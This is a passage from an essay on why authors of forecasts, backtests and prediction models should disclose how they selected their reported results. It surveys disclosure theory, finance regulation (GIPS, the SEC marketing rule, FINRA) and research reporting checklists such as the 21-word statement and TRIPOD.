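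Secrecy usually covers the content of the cases, and an author can describe the selection rule without revealing that content. The CIA could say how Feder chose the issues he scored without naming a country or a year. Even the number of cases might show foreign governments how far the agency relied on the model, so the agency may have a reason to withhold it. In that case the author can at least say that the full record is secret and that somebody else controls it. A consultant can say the same about his clients' records, or let a client draw the sample at random.

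Stating the selection rule will hurt some authors by making their record look worse, which is also why readers want it stated. Honest authors could unfairly lose customers to those who leave the rule out, but only if customers fail to notice the omission.

Stating the selection rule also makes an author easier to hold to account. The publisher of the stock-tip letters never wrote a false sentence about his record. If he had to say how many people he had written to, he would have to reveal the scheme or lie, and an auditor or a court can act on such a lie.

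### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if buyers assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet, sellers will disclose what they know without being asked. Their argument seems to make it unnecessary to ask for the selection rule.

Suppose five forecasters have success rates of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent over their full records. Each can publish the full record for free or say nothing, but can't falsify it. Readers know the five rates but not which forecaster has which, and they will pay more for a forecaster they expect to be more accurate. At first, they expect any silent forecaster to have the average rate, 70 per cent.

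| Rates of the forecasters still silent | What readers expect from silence | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70% | 80 and 90 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 60% | 70 |
| 50, 60 | 55% | 60 |
| 50 | 50% | nobody |

Each time the better forecasters publish, readers lower their opinion of the rest, which gives the best remaining forecaster a reason to publish too. Eventually only the worst forecaster is silent, and readers can infer from his silence exactly how good he is, so a rule forcing him to publish would give them no new information.

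The argument depends on several conditions that real authors and readers often don't meet. One is that publishing a record is no burden. Suppose instead that publishing is as bad for a forecaster as losing seven points of reputation. The forecasters with 90, 80 and 70 per cent still publish. The one with 60 stays silent with the one at 50, because publishing would raise readers' estimate by only five points, from the pair's average of 55. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia studied burdens of this kind in the early 1980s and showed that people disclose only information good enough to outweigh them. Readers who understand this judge the two silent forecasters correctly on average, but can't tell them apart.

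Another condition is that readers know the seller has something to disclose. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that when they don't, sellers with poor results can stay silent. Suppose that 50 of 100 forecasters never kept a full record, and that readers can't tell which 50. The other 50 have records, ten at each of the five rates. The forecasters without records also average 70 per cent, but they have nothing to publish. If those with rates of 50 or 60 per cent stay silent too, the silent group has 70 members, with an average rate of (50 × 70 + 10 × 50 + 10 × 60) / 70, or about 66 per cent. A forecaster with a rate of 70 will therefore publish, but one with 60 won't, because even careful readers will think better of him if he says nothing.

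Dye's case is much like that of someone reading about a backtest. Many researchers don't know how many versions they tried, and readers can't distinguish them from those who know but would rather not say. The case also suggests requiring every author to say whether they kept a count. The 20 forecasters with poor records could then no longer stay silent. They would have to admit that they kept a count or falsely claim that they hadn't.

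A third condition is that sellers can't lie about what they disclose. A forecaster who publishes 100 forecasts might have made 400, and readers can't find out by checking the 100. Market pressure will lead to full disclosure only if someone can check how many forecasts she made, for instance because she posted each one to a dated public list before the event.

Even if all these conditions hold, readers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player decides whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received feedback over repeated rounds. The informed players mostly predicted this, and those who expected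 less suspicion withheld more.

If readers never adjust and keep expecting 70 per cent from any forecaster who is silent, a forecaster with 50 per cent gains 20 points by saying nothing and one with 60 gains ten, so neither will ever publish. Readers will then expect more from these forecasters than they get. They would learn from feedback, but readers of forecasts seldom get any. An investor whose fund disappoints finds out that it did badly, but not usually how many other funds the company had closed before it advertised this one.

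One simple game can't show how suspicious investors or patients are. Still, authors behave as though silence does them little harm. In Zhang's audit, more than half of the papers with a trading test didn't discuss how many strategies the authors had tried, which would be an odd choice if readers assumed the worst about silence. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A general expectation that authors state their selection rule would help readers do this, because an omission is easier to notice when most authors include the statement. If readers are already fully suspicious, the expectation would add very little burden, since careful authors would be disclosing anyway.

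### When selection is useful

Someone could accept all five premises and still think the argument's criticism of selection is too harsh. Readers have limited time, and editors and authors help them by leaving things out.

Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, model a journal that wants to help the public make a decision, such as setting a tax rate. Each published study has a cost, which may simply be the attention it takes away from other studies. A study that leaves the decision unchanged isn't worth that cost, so the journal should publish the results that move people's beliefs furthest. When beliefs and errors follow bell-shaped distributions and mistakes cost the square of their size, it should publish an estimate *X* only if

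|*X* − μ<sub>0</sub>| ≥ (1 + *S*<sup>2</sup>/σ<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>) √*c*

Here μ<sub>0</sub> is the effect the public expects, σ<sub>0</sub> is the standard deviation of its beliefs, *S* is the study's standard error and *c* is the cost of publishing. If the public expects an effect of 0, both σ<sub>0</sub> and *S* are 1, and *c* is 0.25, the journal should publish only estimates above 1 or below −1.

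Frankel and Kasy prove that whenever the chance of publication depends on the estimate, as it does under this rule, published estimates are biased and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable. In the example, if the true effect is 0.5, the journal publishes about 38 per cent of studies, and their estimates average about 1.09, more than twice the true effect. A reader who knows the publication rule and how often researchers carry out such studies can allow for this. She can even learn something when the journal publishes nothing, since this suggests that any study that took place found nothing surprising. A reader who knows that some studies go unpublished, but not how many, doesn't know how to correct her beliefs.

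Frankel and Kasy therefore defend choosing which results to highlight, but their reasoning doesn't support hiding the selection rule. In their model, the only reason to leave out a result is the cost of publishing it. Without that cost, they say, it would be best to publish every result, or better still all the raw data. A sentence on how the author chose the cases takes very little of the reader's attention. The model also assumes that the journal and its readers have the same goals. Frankel and Kasy stress that they leave out the incentives of researchers and journals, so the model can't be used to justify the choices of an author who is selling a forecasting service.

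Selection can be useful even when the person doing it has something to gain. In *Strategic sample selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked whether a decision maker learns more or less from the highest results in a larger set than from the same number of random results. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives everyday versions of the question. Should an examiner choose the questions at random, or let the candidate pick her favourites from a longer list? Do doctors learn more about a treatment from giving it to random patients or to the healthiest ones?

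Whether selection helps or harms the decision maker depends on the reverse hazard rate of the data, which is the probability density at a given result divided by the probability of a result no higher than that. Selection helps if the ratio of the rate at a high result to the rate at a lower one always grows with the quantity being measured, and harms if that ratio always shrinks. Normally distributed measurement errors meet the first condition, so selection helps in that case.

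A selected result can be more informative than a random one if the reader knows how it was selected. Suppose a researcher measures a drug's effect ten times, each time with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1, and reports only the highest measurement. On average it will be 1.54 too high, but its standard deviation will be only about 0.59. A reader who knows it was the highest of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than one random measurement would give. A reader who doesn't know will overestimate the effect by 1.54 on average, which is more than the standard deviation of a single measurement. Both would do better with all ten results, since their average has a standard deviation of only 0.32.

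Reliability claims more often count hits and misses, and a reader who knows the selection rule may then learn that the evidence is almost worthless. Suppose a model is equally likely to be one that is right 50 per cent of the time or one that is right 90 per cent of the time, and its author reports one correct forecast. If the author picked that forecast at random, the chance that the model is the better one rises from 50 to 64 per cent. If the author made ten independent forecasts and reported the best, the chance stays at about 50 per cent, because even the weaker model would produce at least one correct forecast 999 times in 1,000.

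## Disclosure rules and proposals in finance

A reader can correct for a figure being the best of ten only if the seller discloses it. When managers have invested real money, regulators and professional bodies mostly ask firms to show the whole record, or enough of it for a client to see what a selected part leaves out. A backtest has no clients or closed accounts, so its whole record is the list of everything the researcher tried, and the templates for reporting that list are all voluntary.

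### Composites and closed accounts

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are a voluntary code run by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. They are meant to stop a manager from showing prospective clients only the account that did best. A firm that claims to follow the code must group accounts with the same strategy into a composite and report the composite's average return, weighted by account size. Every account that pays fees and lets the manager decide what to buy must be in at least one composite. The firm may not move an account to another composite unless the client's instructions change or the firm redefines the composite.

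When a client leaves, the account's past returns stay in the composite, which avoids the survivorship bias of databases that delete closed funds. A composite that returned 5 per cent in a year still shows 5 per cent for that year after its worst accounts have closed.

Firms must present at least five years of results, or all results since the strategy began if it is younger, and build up to ten years. Closed strategies can also drop out of a firm's record, so a firm must keep a closed composite on its list of composites for at least five years and give the list to any prospective client who asks.

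The code still gives firms some discretion over which accounts they report. They may leave out accounts that pay no fee, so a manager can try several strategies with the firm's own money and offer clients only the one that did well, much as fund companies do with incubation. The firm also judges which clients have imposed so many restrictions that their accounts don't represent the strategy. The code recommends, but doesn't require, that an outside verifier check the firm's procedures, and this check doesn't establish that any particular report is accurate.

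### The SEC's marketing rule

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates advertising by investment advisers under Rule 206(4)-1, usually called the marketing rule. Advisers have had to comply with the current version since November 2022. They must be fair and balanced in choosing which results and time periods to present.

The requirement for time periods is more exact. An adviser who advertises a portfolio's return must give the results for the past one, five and ten years with equal prominence, ending no earlier than the last calendar year-end. If the portfolio is too young for one of these periods, the adviser must instead give its return since it began. An adviser whose strategy earned 25 per cent last year and 3 per cent a year over ten years therefore has to show both figures. Private funds are exempt from the fixed periods but not from the general standard. An adviser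 who shows one of several portfolios run in the same way may leave out others only if doing so doesn't make the results materially higher.

Advisers may advertise an extract, such as the technology shares in a mixed portfolio, if they provide the results of the whole portfolio or offer to do so promptly. SEC staff had also told advisers to show each extract's return after fees, even though clients pay fees on the whole portfolio. The staff revised that guidance on 19 March 2025 (Cruz, Erlandsen and colleagues, 2025, *Past Guidance is No Assurance of Future Guidance*). According to Thompson Hine's *SEC Updates Marketing Rule FAQs*, an adviser may now show an extract's return before fees alone if it labels the figure as gross and shows the whole portfolio's returns, before and after fees, at least as prominently and over a period that covers the extract's. The change loosens the guidance on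 fees but is probably better for anyone worried about selection, because advisers who use it must include the whole portfolio's results in the advertisement itself.

In January 2026 the SEC staff also relaxed its position on which fees advisers must deduct from advertised returns. A footnote to the SEC's 2020 explanation of the rule had told advisers to deduct the fee they expected new clients to pay if it was higher than the fee past clients had paid. Mondaq's *New SEC Staff Guidance Eases Restrictive Model Fee and Promoter Requirements* explains that the staff now reads the footnote in light of the rule's general ban on misleading advertisements. Suppose a strategy earned 7 per cent before fees, past clients paid 0.5 per cent and new clients will pay 1 per cent. Whether the adviser may show a return of 6.5 per cent or must show 6 per cent now depends on the rest of the advertisement.

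An older version of the rule came closer to requiring the full record of individual stock tips. An adviser who advertised profitable past recommendations had to list, or offer to list, all recommendations from at least the past year, which the publisher of the stock-tip letters would have found hard to do. The current rule requires only that references to specific advice be fair and balanced, so readers depend more on the adviser's own judgment of what is fair.

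Hypothetical performance means results that none of the adviser's portfolios achieved. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), it includes backtests, the results of model portfolios, and targeted or projected returns. An adviser may advertise it only if the firm has policies designed to ensure that the figures are relevant to the likely finances and goals of the intended audience, explains the criteria and assumptions behind the figures, and explains the risks and limitations of relying on them. A client could argue that picking the best of several hundred backtests is one of those limitations, but the rule's text doesn't mention the number of versions tried.

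### FINRA on backtests and projections

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, has been stricter. Its Rule 2210 forbids brokers to predict performance or imply that past performance will recur, with a few exceptions. In the 2019 *Interpretive letter to Meredith F. Henning, Foreside*, FINRA staff restated their long-standing position that showing backtests to retail investors breaks the rule, but accepted a request to show institutions the backtest of an index that a fund tracked.

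The firm had agreed to eleven conditions. The index had to follow rules fixed in advance, and the backtest had to cover at least ten years and several kinds of market. The firm had to deduct the fund's current fees, show the fund's real results prominently and separately, and warn that the index's designers had applied its criteria "retroactively with the benefit of hindsight".

The ten-year minimum limits the effect of luck, but the best of 1,000 worthless versions would still be expected to show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1. None of the eleven conditions requires the designers to disclose how many versions of the index they had tested.

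Evidence on index funds suggests that this matters. *Finance Is Not Excused* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2021) cites a study of all the exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a company's) launched in the United States between 1993 and 2014. The strategies behind them beat the market by about 5 per cent a year before launch and roughly matched it afterwards. Another study found that the median time between defining an index and launching a fund on it fell from almost three years in 2000 to 77 days in 2011, so buyers had hardly any live results.

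FINRA has since changed its treatment of projections, but not of backtests. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that the SEC approved the change in October 2026, so brokers may now give projected or targeted returns for a security, portfolio or strategy. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, lists the conditions, which closely follow the SEC's marketing rule. Firms must have policies on the audience for projections, explain the criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of where each projection came from. They generally can't put projections in material for the general public.

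The final version is weaker than the one FINRA proposed in February, which required firms to have a reasonable basis for their assumptions and to keep written records supporting it. FINRA called this requirement foundational because without it projections might rest on guesswork. In its *Response to Comments* (2026), published in June, FINRA dropped the express requirement and argued that its general standards for communications give equivalent protection. That may be true of the duty to have a reasonable basis, but an examiner would have learned more about how a firm arrived at a figure from the original records than from a note of its source. State securities regulators had said they could not support the rule change without stronger safeguards for retail investors.

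Several industry groups also asked FINRA to allow backtests on the same terms as the SEC. They argued that a new strategy has no live record, and that clients considering the same product may receive different information depending on whether they use an adviser or a broker. FINRA declined because backtests were outside the scope of its proposal, and took no position on the merits. One commenter argued that the studies behind FINRA's caution were dated and that researchers now have better ways to validate backtests. Better methods do exist, but one of them, the deflated Sharpe ratio, requires the number of trials, which neither regulator makes firms report.

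FINRA requires something close to a selection rule in one case, when a broker offers an interactive tool that picks securities and estimates the chances of different investment outcomes. The broker must describe the range of investments considered, explain how the tool chooses among them, disclose whether it favours any and why, and say that investments it left out may be as good or better. A seller of a backtested strategy could make the same disclosures in a few sentences.

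### Templates for disclosing trials

In 2018 Frank Fabozzi and Marcos López de Prado published *Being Honest in Backtest Reporting*, which offers a template for telling clients and senior managers about the tests behind a strategy. In *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019), López de Prado argues that researchers should disclose the intermediate results they discarded, and uses the discarded results of a real search to estimate a strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio. Reporting the results is more useful than reporting only how many there were, because a reader can then work out the variance of the results and the effective number of trials.

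*A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) has a longer checklist. It opens with a strategy that buys shares whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and bets against those with U. The strategy beat the market by nearly 6 per cent a year from 1963 to 2015, rarely traded, did well in the financial crisis and looked good in both halves of the period. Ticker letters allow thousands of such rules, so a worthless one can look good in both halves by chance. Of 2,000 independent worthless rules, we would expect about 45 to have returns at least two standard errors above zero in the first half, and one of those to do so again in the second.

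The protocol groups its questions under seven headings: the motive for the research, multiple testing, the choice of data, cross-validation, changes in the market, complexity, and the culture of the firm. Several of them bear on what a researcher should disclose:

- Did she keep track of every model and variable she tried, including the failures?
- If she combined variables, did she count all the possible combinations?
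- Did she test everything on her list, or stop at the first thing that worked?
- Did she fix the period, the treatment of outliers and any rescaling of the data before she began?
- Did she change the model after it failed on the data she had held back?

The question about stopping is useful because the number of tests run can understate the chance of a false finding. Suppose a researcher lists 20 worthless variables and tests them one at a time at the 5 per cent level until one passes. She has a 64 per cent chance of finding one that does. If the first one passes, she can truthfully report a single trial, but it would help readers more to know that the list had 20 variables.

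Arnott and his colleagues take a similar view of combinations. If a researcher starts with 20 variables and multiplies two pairs of them, she has run 22 tests, but they want her to allow for all 190 possible pairs. That would raise the threshold for treating a result as more than luck by about 43 per cent, if the results vary as much as before. She might well have tested more pairs if the first two had failed, which is a reason to count them all, though it may seem harsh to include tests she never ran.

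Arnott and colleagues don't think it is enough to count the strategies tried. They cite a study in which Chordia, Goyal and Saretto tested 2.1 million trading strategies, using a threshold raised to account for the number of tests. Seventeen strategies passed, including one that ranks companies by a ratio whose denominator is rental commitments four years ahead. Arnott and colleagues see little economic sense in any of the seventeen, and recommend testing only hypotheses that have a reason behind them from the start. But a reader can't easily check whether the researcher had that reason before seeing the results. Arnott and colleagues admit that explanations are easy to invent afterwards, and that researchers would often have found a story for the opposite result too.

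Zhang proposes a much shorter minimum disclosure of six lines, meant for trading systems built on language models but usable for most backtests. It could be applied, for example, to a simple strategy that Bailey and López de Prado use to show how quickly the number of versions grows. An investor buys on a fixed day of the month and sells on a later one, which gives 435 possible pairs of days.

Suppose a researcher tries all 435 rules on ten years of prices for one index fund, and the best rule is to buy on the 9th and sell on the 16th. It earns 8.4 per cent a year above the risk-free rate before costs, with a standard deviation of 8 per cent. The rows below follow Zhang's six lines and add a seventh for choices made before the search.

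| Item | What the researcher reports |
|---|---|
| Test period and number of assets | January 2016 to December 2025, one index fund. I chose the days using all ten years and held nothing back. |
| Language model, its training cutoff, and whether the test comes later | No language model. I knew how the market had moved in all ten years. |
| Trading costs, and the cost at which the profit vanishes | 0.05% of the amount traded, 24 trades a year, 1.2% a year in total. The profit vanishes at 0.35% a trade. |
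| Number of versions searched | 435, covering every pair of days. Their annual Sharpe ratios after costs have a variance of 0.1. |
| Result corrected for the search | Sharpe ratio 0.90 after costs. Deflated score 0.43 if the 435 trials are independent, 0.74 if they amount to about 40. |
| Comparison with a simple alternative | Holding the fund throughout: Sharpe ratio 0.60. Holding it for five random trading days a month, at the same costs: 0.14 on average. |
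| Choices made before the search | The fund and the 2016 start date came from an earlier project on the same prices. I have no count of its trials. |

An advertisement could truthfully report a ten-year backtest with a Sharpe ratio of 0.90, against 0.60 for the fund itself. If this strategy had been the only version tried, its score would be above 0.99. With 435 independent trials, the expected best Sharpe ratio from luck alone is about 0.95, slightly higher than this strategy's. The researcher doesn't need to determine how many independent trials her search amounted to, because the score is below the usual threshold of 0.95 even at the lower estimate. The disclosure takes about 150 words.

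### Compliance and enforcement

Few researchers provide anything like this. Bailey and López de Prado noted in 2021 that most academic journals did not require authors to report how many computer trials they had run to reach a discovery. In Zhang's audit, only five of the 75 papers with a trading test included all three of trading costs, a control for leaked information and a trial count. Most of those 75 papers appeared before Zhang proposed the six lines, so the audit provides a baseline but can't show whether the proposal works.

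The SEC has punished firms for misleading track records, but usually on grounds other than a failure to disclose how the results were selected. In 2014 F-Squared Investments paid 35 million dollars after advertising seven years of backtested results as the returns of real clients. The backtest also contained a calculation error that made the results reflect trading signals earlier than they should have. The first case under the current marketing rule, in 2023, concerned Titan Global Capital Management, which had advertised annualised returns of up to 2,700 per cent for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan calculated the figure by assuming that the strategy's performance in its first three weeks would continue for a whole year.

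Most marketing-rule cases have involved hypothetical performance, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*. In 2024, the SEC fined five advisers who had advertised it without adopting the required policies on its intended audience, as Almazora notes. An examiner can establish this violation fairly easily by looking at a public website and asking for the policy. Showing that a backtest was the best of 500 would require the firm's research files, and a firm that doesn't count its backtests has little to hand over. These cases may have made advisers more careful about who sees a backtest, but they give advisers no particular reason to record how many they ran.

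A trial count is also hard for outsiders to check. An auditor can compare a software log with the published number, but a researcher can first run a few hundred versions on another computer. Researchers will have more reason to do this if clients start to penalise high counts.

Even an honest researcher's disclosure can be incomplete, because she inherits choices from people who worked on the same data. Arnott and colleagues imagine 20 parallel universes with the same market history. In each one, a researcher picks a different model and tests it once, and the model works in only one universe. The successful researcher accurately reports a single trial, but one success in 20 is about what chance would produce. In the real world, the other 19 may be her colleagues or researchers whose papers she read as a student.

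Holding back data doesn't remove the problem either. Someone designing a strategy today knows that share prices collapsed in 2008, and will probably avoid rules that would have done badly then, even if she doesn't load the 2008 prices until the final test. Some researchers have tried to extend data from American company accounts back to the 1920s, which gives them figures that nobody has searched by computer. But anyone who knows about the Great Depression has some idea what those figures will show. Arnott and his colleagues conclude that the only true out-of-sample test is live trading.

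## Disclosure statements, reporting checklists and registration in research

In academic research, journals, reviewers and colleagues, rather than a regulator like the SEC, decide what authors must disclose about how they chose their results. Since 2011 they have tried short disclosure statements, long reporting checklists and dated public plans, and there is now some evidence on how well each works.

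### Six requirements and 21 words

After showing by simulation that flexible analysis can raise the false-positive rate to 61 per cent, Simmons and colleagues proposed six requirements for authors:

- Decide before collecting data when to stop, and report the rule.
- Collect at least 20 observations in each experimental group, or explain why that would cost too much.
- List every variable collected.
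- Report every experimental condition, including those that failed.
- After dropping any observations, also report the results with them included.
- After adjusting for another variable, also report the results without the adjustment.

The stopping rule can be arbitrary. A researcher may decide to test as many people as she can before the end of term, because the date doesn't depend on her results.

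Simmons and colleagues also suggest adding the word "only" to each list, as in "participants reported only their age and gender". An author who then leaves a measure off the list has written something false, which could end a career, whereas leaving it out of an ordinary description has few consequences. Simmons and colleagues applied the requirements to their own experiment, in which a Beatles song appeared to make students younger. The full list of measures also included how old the students felt, and those who heard the Beatles felt slightly older, though not significantly so. Simmons and colleagues thought the full version would be almost impossible to publish.

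Finance researchers usually deal with multiple trials by setting a stricter threshold for significance. "False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) considers this as an alternative to disclosure requirements but rejects it, because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given result, and an unclear rule for counting them would give researchers one more thing to choose. The paper supports making data public but does not treat it as a solution, because few readers will download and re-analyse a file, and an author who is free to leave a condition out of the paper could leave it out of the file too.

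A year later, *A 21 Word Solution* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2012) reduced the idea to one sentence that authors could paste into a paper. The sentence begins "We report" and commits them to four disclosures.

| Words in the statement | What the author must now reveal | What she can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "how we determined our sample size" | That she kept testing until the result was significant, if she did | The results she saw along the way |
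| "all data exclusions (if any)" | That she dropped some participants | The result with those participants included |
| "all manipulations" | A condition that didn't work | Comparisons between conditions that she tried and abandoned |
| "all measures in the study" | Questions on which the treatment had no effect | The results for those questions |

The statement is easier to adopt than the six requirements but commits authors to less. The researchers in the Beatles experiment could have listed the father's age among their measures, printed only the adjusted result and still signed the statement truthfully. A longer version now in use closes much of this gap by having authors promise to report all their analyses, including every model they tested, and to say whether they set the criteria for excluding data before the analysis.

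### Who adopted the statement

The 21-word statement was voluntary. In *21 Words that signal disclosure* (Simonsohn, 2012), an announcement to colleagues, Simonsohn explained that it was meant to let researchers who already agreed show that their findings deserved more confidence, rather than to convert sceptics. *Management Science* began requiring disclosure in 2013, and *Psychological Science* did so in January 2014.

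For other journals, the three psychologists and some colleagues wrote a standard disclosure request that reviewers could include in every review. They published it on their blog in *Reviewers are asking for it* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013). A reviewer who asks a single author for disclosure may seem to accuse him of something and may reveal her own identity. Neither problem arises if many reviewers send everyone the same request.

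Other journals resisted such a requirement. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), looking back at the influence of their original article, reported that none of the top journals of the American Psychological Association had introduced one. The editorial board of the *Journal of Consumer Research* had rejected the idea because it might dull "some of the joy scholars may find in their craft".

They also checked how new experiments in three leading psychology journals cited the 2011 article. Twenty-three citations concerned its advice on disclosure, but only four accompanied a statement that the authors had disclosed all their measures, conditions and exclusions and their rule for the sample size. The most common kind of citation mentioned only the minimum of 20 people per group, often in a study that barely met it. The three authors now regret that number, since 20 men and 20 women are too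 few to show reliably that men weigh more. Some of the other 19 papers may have disclosed everything without citing the article, so the count is weak evidence of how often authors disclosed.

Replication Index's *The R-Index of Simmons et al.'s 21 Word Solution* (2014), a post on a researcher's blog, gives a more favourable early result. It scores how likely the results are to replicate in 11 articles that claimed to follow the standards. The average was 75 per cent, and six articles scored above 90. Of 18 comparison articles from the journal *Science*, only one scored above 90 and 13 scored below 50. But researchers who already ran large, careful studies were probably the most willing to make the claim, so the difference doesn't show that making it improved anyone's work. The *Science* articles also reported several studies each, while six of the 11 that made the claim reported just one.

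Even if every author signs the statement, readers have to take the authors' word, and Simmons and colleagues concede that their requirements won't stop deliberate deception. The statement also covers only "the study", so someone who runs 20 studies of an effect that doesn't exist can publish the one that reached significance and sign truthfully. The statement doesn't reveal the other 19, but if it prevents flexible analysis, getting each false finding this way takes many more studies.

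### How medical researchers score prediction models

Medical researchers publish thousands of prediction models a year, most of which estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. They usually score a model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

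Suppose three patients who fell ill had predicted risks of 60, 40 and 20 per cent, and four who stayed well had risks of 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. There are 12 ways to pair an ill patient with a well one, and the ill patient had the higher predicted risk in nine of them, so the AUC is 0.75. If the researchers add two healthy volunteers, each with a predicted risk of 1 per cent, the ill patient has the higher risk in all six new pairs. The AUC rises to 15/18, or 0.83, although the model hasn't changed. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers selected the participants.

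Textbooks and papers often call an AUC above 0.7 acceptable, above 0.8 excellent and above 0.9 outstanding. These cut-offs have no scientific basis, but they may give researchers a target. To test this, one team downloaded PubMed, a database of medical papers, in July 2022 and searched more than 19 million abstracts. They extracted 306,888 AUC values from 96,986 abstracts and set aside the 31 per cent that were limits of confidence intervals.

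If nobody had aimed at the cut-offs, the remaining values should have followed a fairly smooth curve, but there were too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below 0.8. The pattern was the same when the team kept only the highest value in each abstract. It also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for novelty or impact, and this suggests that authors were responsible, not just editors. The team couldn't tell from the search which papers had inflated scores. It also read only abstracts, so some authors may have reported their weaker models in the full text.

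A researcher could reach a target AUC of 0.80 without inventing data, by making several attempts and reporting only the best score. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.77 and its measured value has a standard error of 0.03. A single attempt has about a 16 per cent chance of exceeding 0.80, and the chance that at least one of five independent attempts does so is about 58 per cent. Real attempts on the same patients would give similar results, so the chance would be lower. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell how many attempts there were.

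### TRIPOD, PROBAST and REFORMS

The main checklist for reporting clinical prediction models is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis), which 11 medical journals published simultaneously in 2015. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced its 22 main items with 27 that also cover machine learning. Several items concern how the sample was selected.

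| Subject | What authors report under the 2015 list | What the 2024 list adds |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | The type of source, and the dates | Why they used these data, and how representative they are |
| Participants | Setting, eligibility criteria, and numbers with and without the outcome | No major change |
| Missing data | How they handled it | Their reasons for omitting any data |
| Building the model | The type of model and every step in building it | Why they chose that type, and how they tuned its settings |
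| Testing on other patients | How those patients differ from the ones used to build the model | No major change |
| Plans | Whether a protocol is available | Where to find the protocol and registration, or a statement that there is none |

The last row matters because authors who never registered a study now have to say so, in line with Dye's argument about silence. But no item requires authors to report how many models they fitted and abandoned. A conscientious author would mention the abandoned models when describing how the model was built, but another could describe only the steps that led to the final model.

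Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist isn't a test of quality, since an author can describe a bad study completely. Readers and reviewers can assess quality with PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool). *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) expanded the 2019 version from 20 questions to 34, with 16 about model development and 18 about evaluation. One question is whether the inclusions and exclusions produced a representative set of participants. Others are whether the researchers scored the model only on the patients they used to build it, and whether information leaked from the test data.

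Suppose a team has 200 measurements of each patient, uses all the patients to pick the ten measurements that best predict recovery, and then cross-validates an equation built from those ten. The score will be too high because the team has already used the held-back patients to pick the measurements. To avoid this, the team has to pick the measurements again in each round of cross-validation, without the held-back patients.

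An assessor can answer such questions only if the authors have reported what they did. Collins (2022) warns in *Reporting guidelines for prognosis research* that poor reporting often leads to a rating of "unclear". Collins also cites a review of 232 covid-19 prediction models in which the reviewers rated 226 at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk.

REFORMS, a 32-question checklist by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024), applies to machine learning in any science. It asks researchers to define the population their claim is about, describe every model they trained and explain how they selected the ones they report. It also asks for the settings in which they don't expect the findings to hold. That information would have helped in the dispute over which conflicts suit game theory. As with TRIPOD, readers have to take the researchers' answers on trust.

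### Whether authors follow the checklists

Heus, Damen and colleagues, in *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (2018), scored 146 papers published before TRIPOD as a baseline. The median paper fully reported 44 per cent of the TRIPOD items. Authors gave the source of data for 95 per cent of the models and the eligibility criteria for 79 per cent, but the full procedure for building the model for only 24 per cent. Readers therefore usually could not tell how the researchers had arrived at the published model. When authors tested a model on new patients, they seldom fully compared those patients with the ones used to build it.

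Later evidence gives little sign that publishing a checklist changes what authors write. In the same lecture, Collins describes a small study that found no discernible improvement in reporting between papers from 2012 to 2014 and papers from 2016 and 2017, although researchers had begun to use better methods. For example, the share who checked whether predicted risks matched the observed ones rose from 21 to 87 per cent.

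Singh (2025) made a similar comparison for the 2024 checklist in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*. Singh scored 522 abstracts about AI prediction models in orthopaedic surgery, 214 from the 18 months before the checklist was published and 308 from the 18 months after.

| Reported in the abstract | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of participants and of outcomes | 32.7% | 39.9% |
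| Performance with a measure of its uncertainty | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Registration of the study | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a useful gain. The first row is consistent with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 15. Many of the later papers must also have been finished before the checklist came out, and Singh was the only person who scored the abstracts. These limitations are less likely to explain the low figures for registration, which only four of the 522 abstracts mentioned.

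*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026), the newest large review, covers 53 studies. On average, those that used conventional statistics followed 38.1 per cent of the items on the 2015 checklist, and those that used machine learning followed 28.4 per cent of the items on the 2024 checklist. The comparison is unfair to the machine-learning studies because they all appeared before the 2024 checklist, whereas the conventional studies appeared at least five years after the 2015 one. For 52 per cent of the models, Partheniadis and colleagues couldn't tell how the researchers had recruited the patients.

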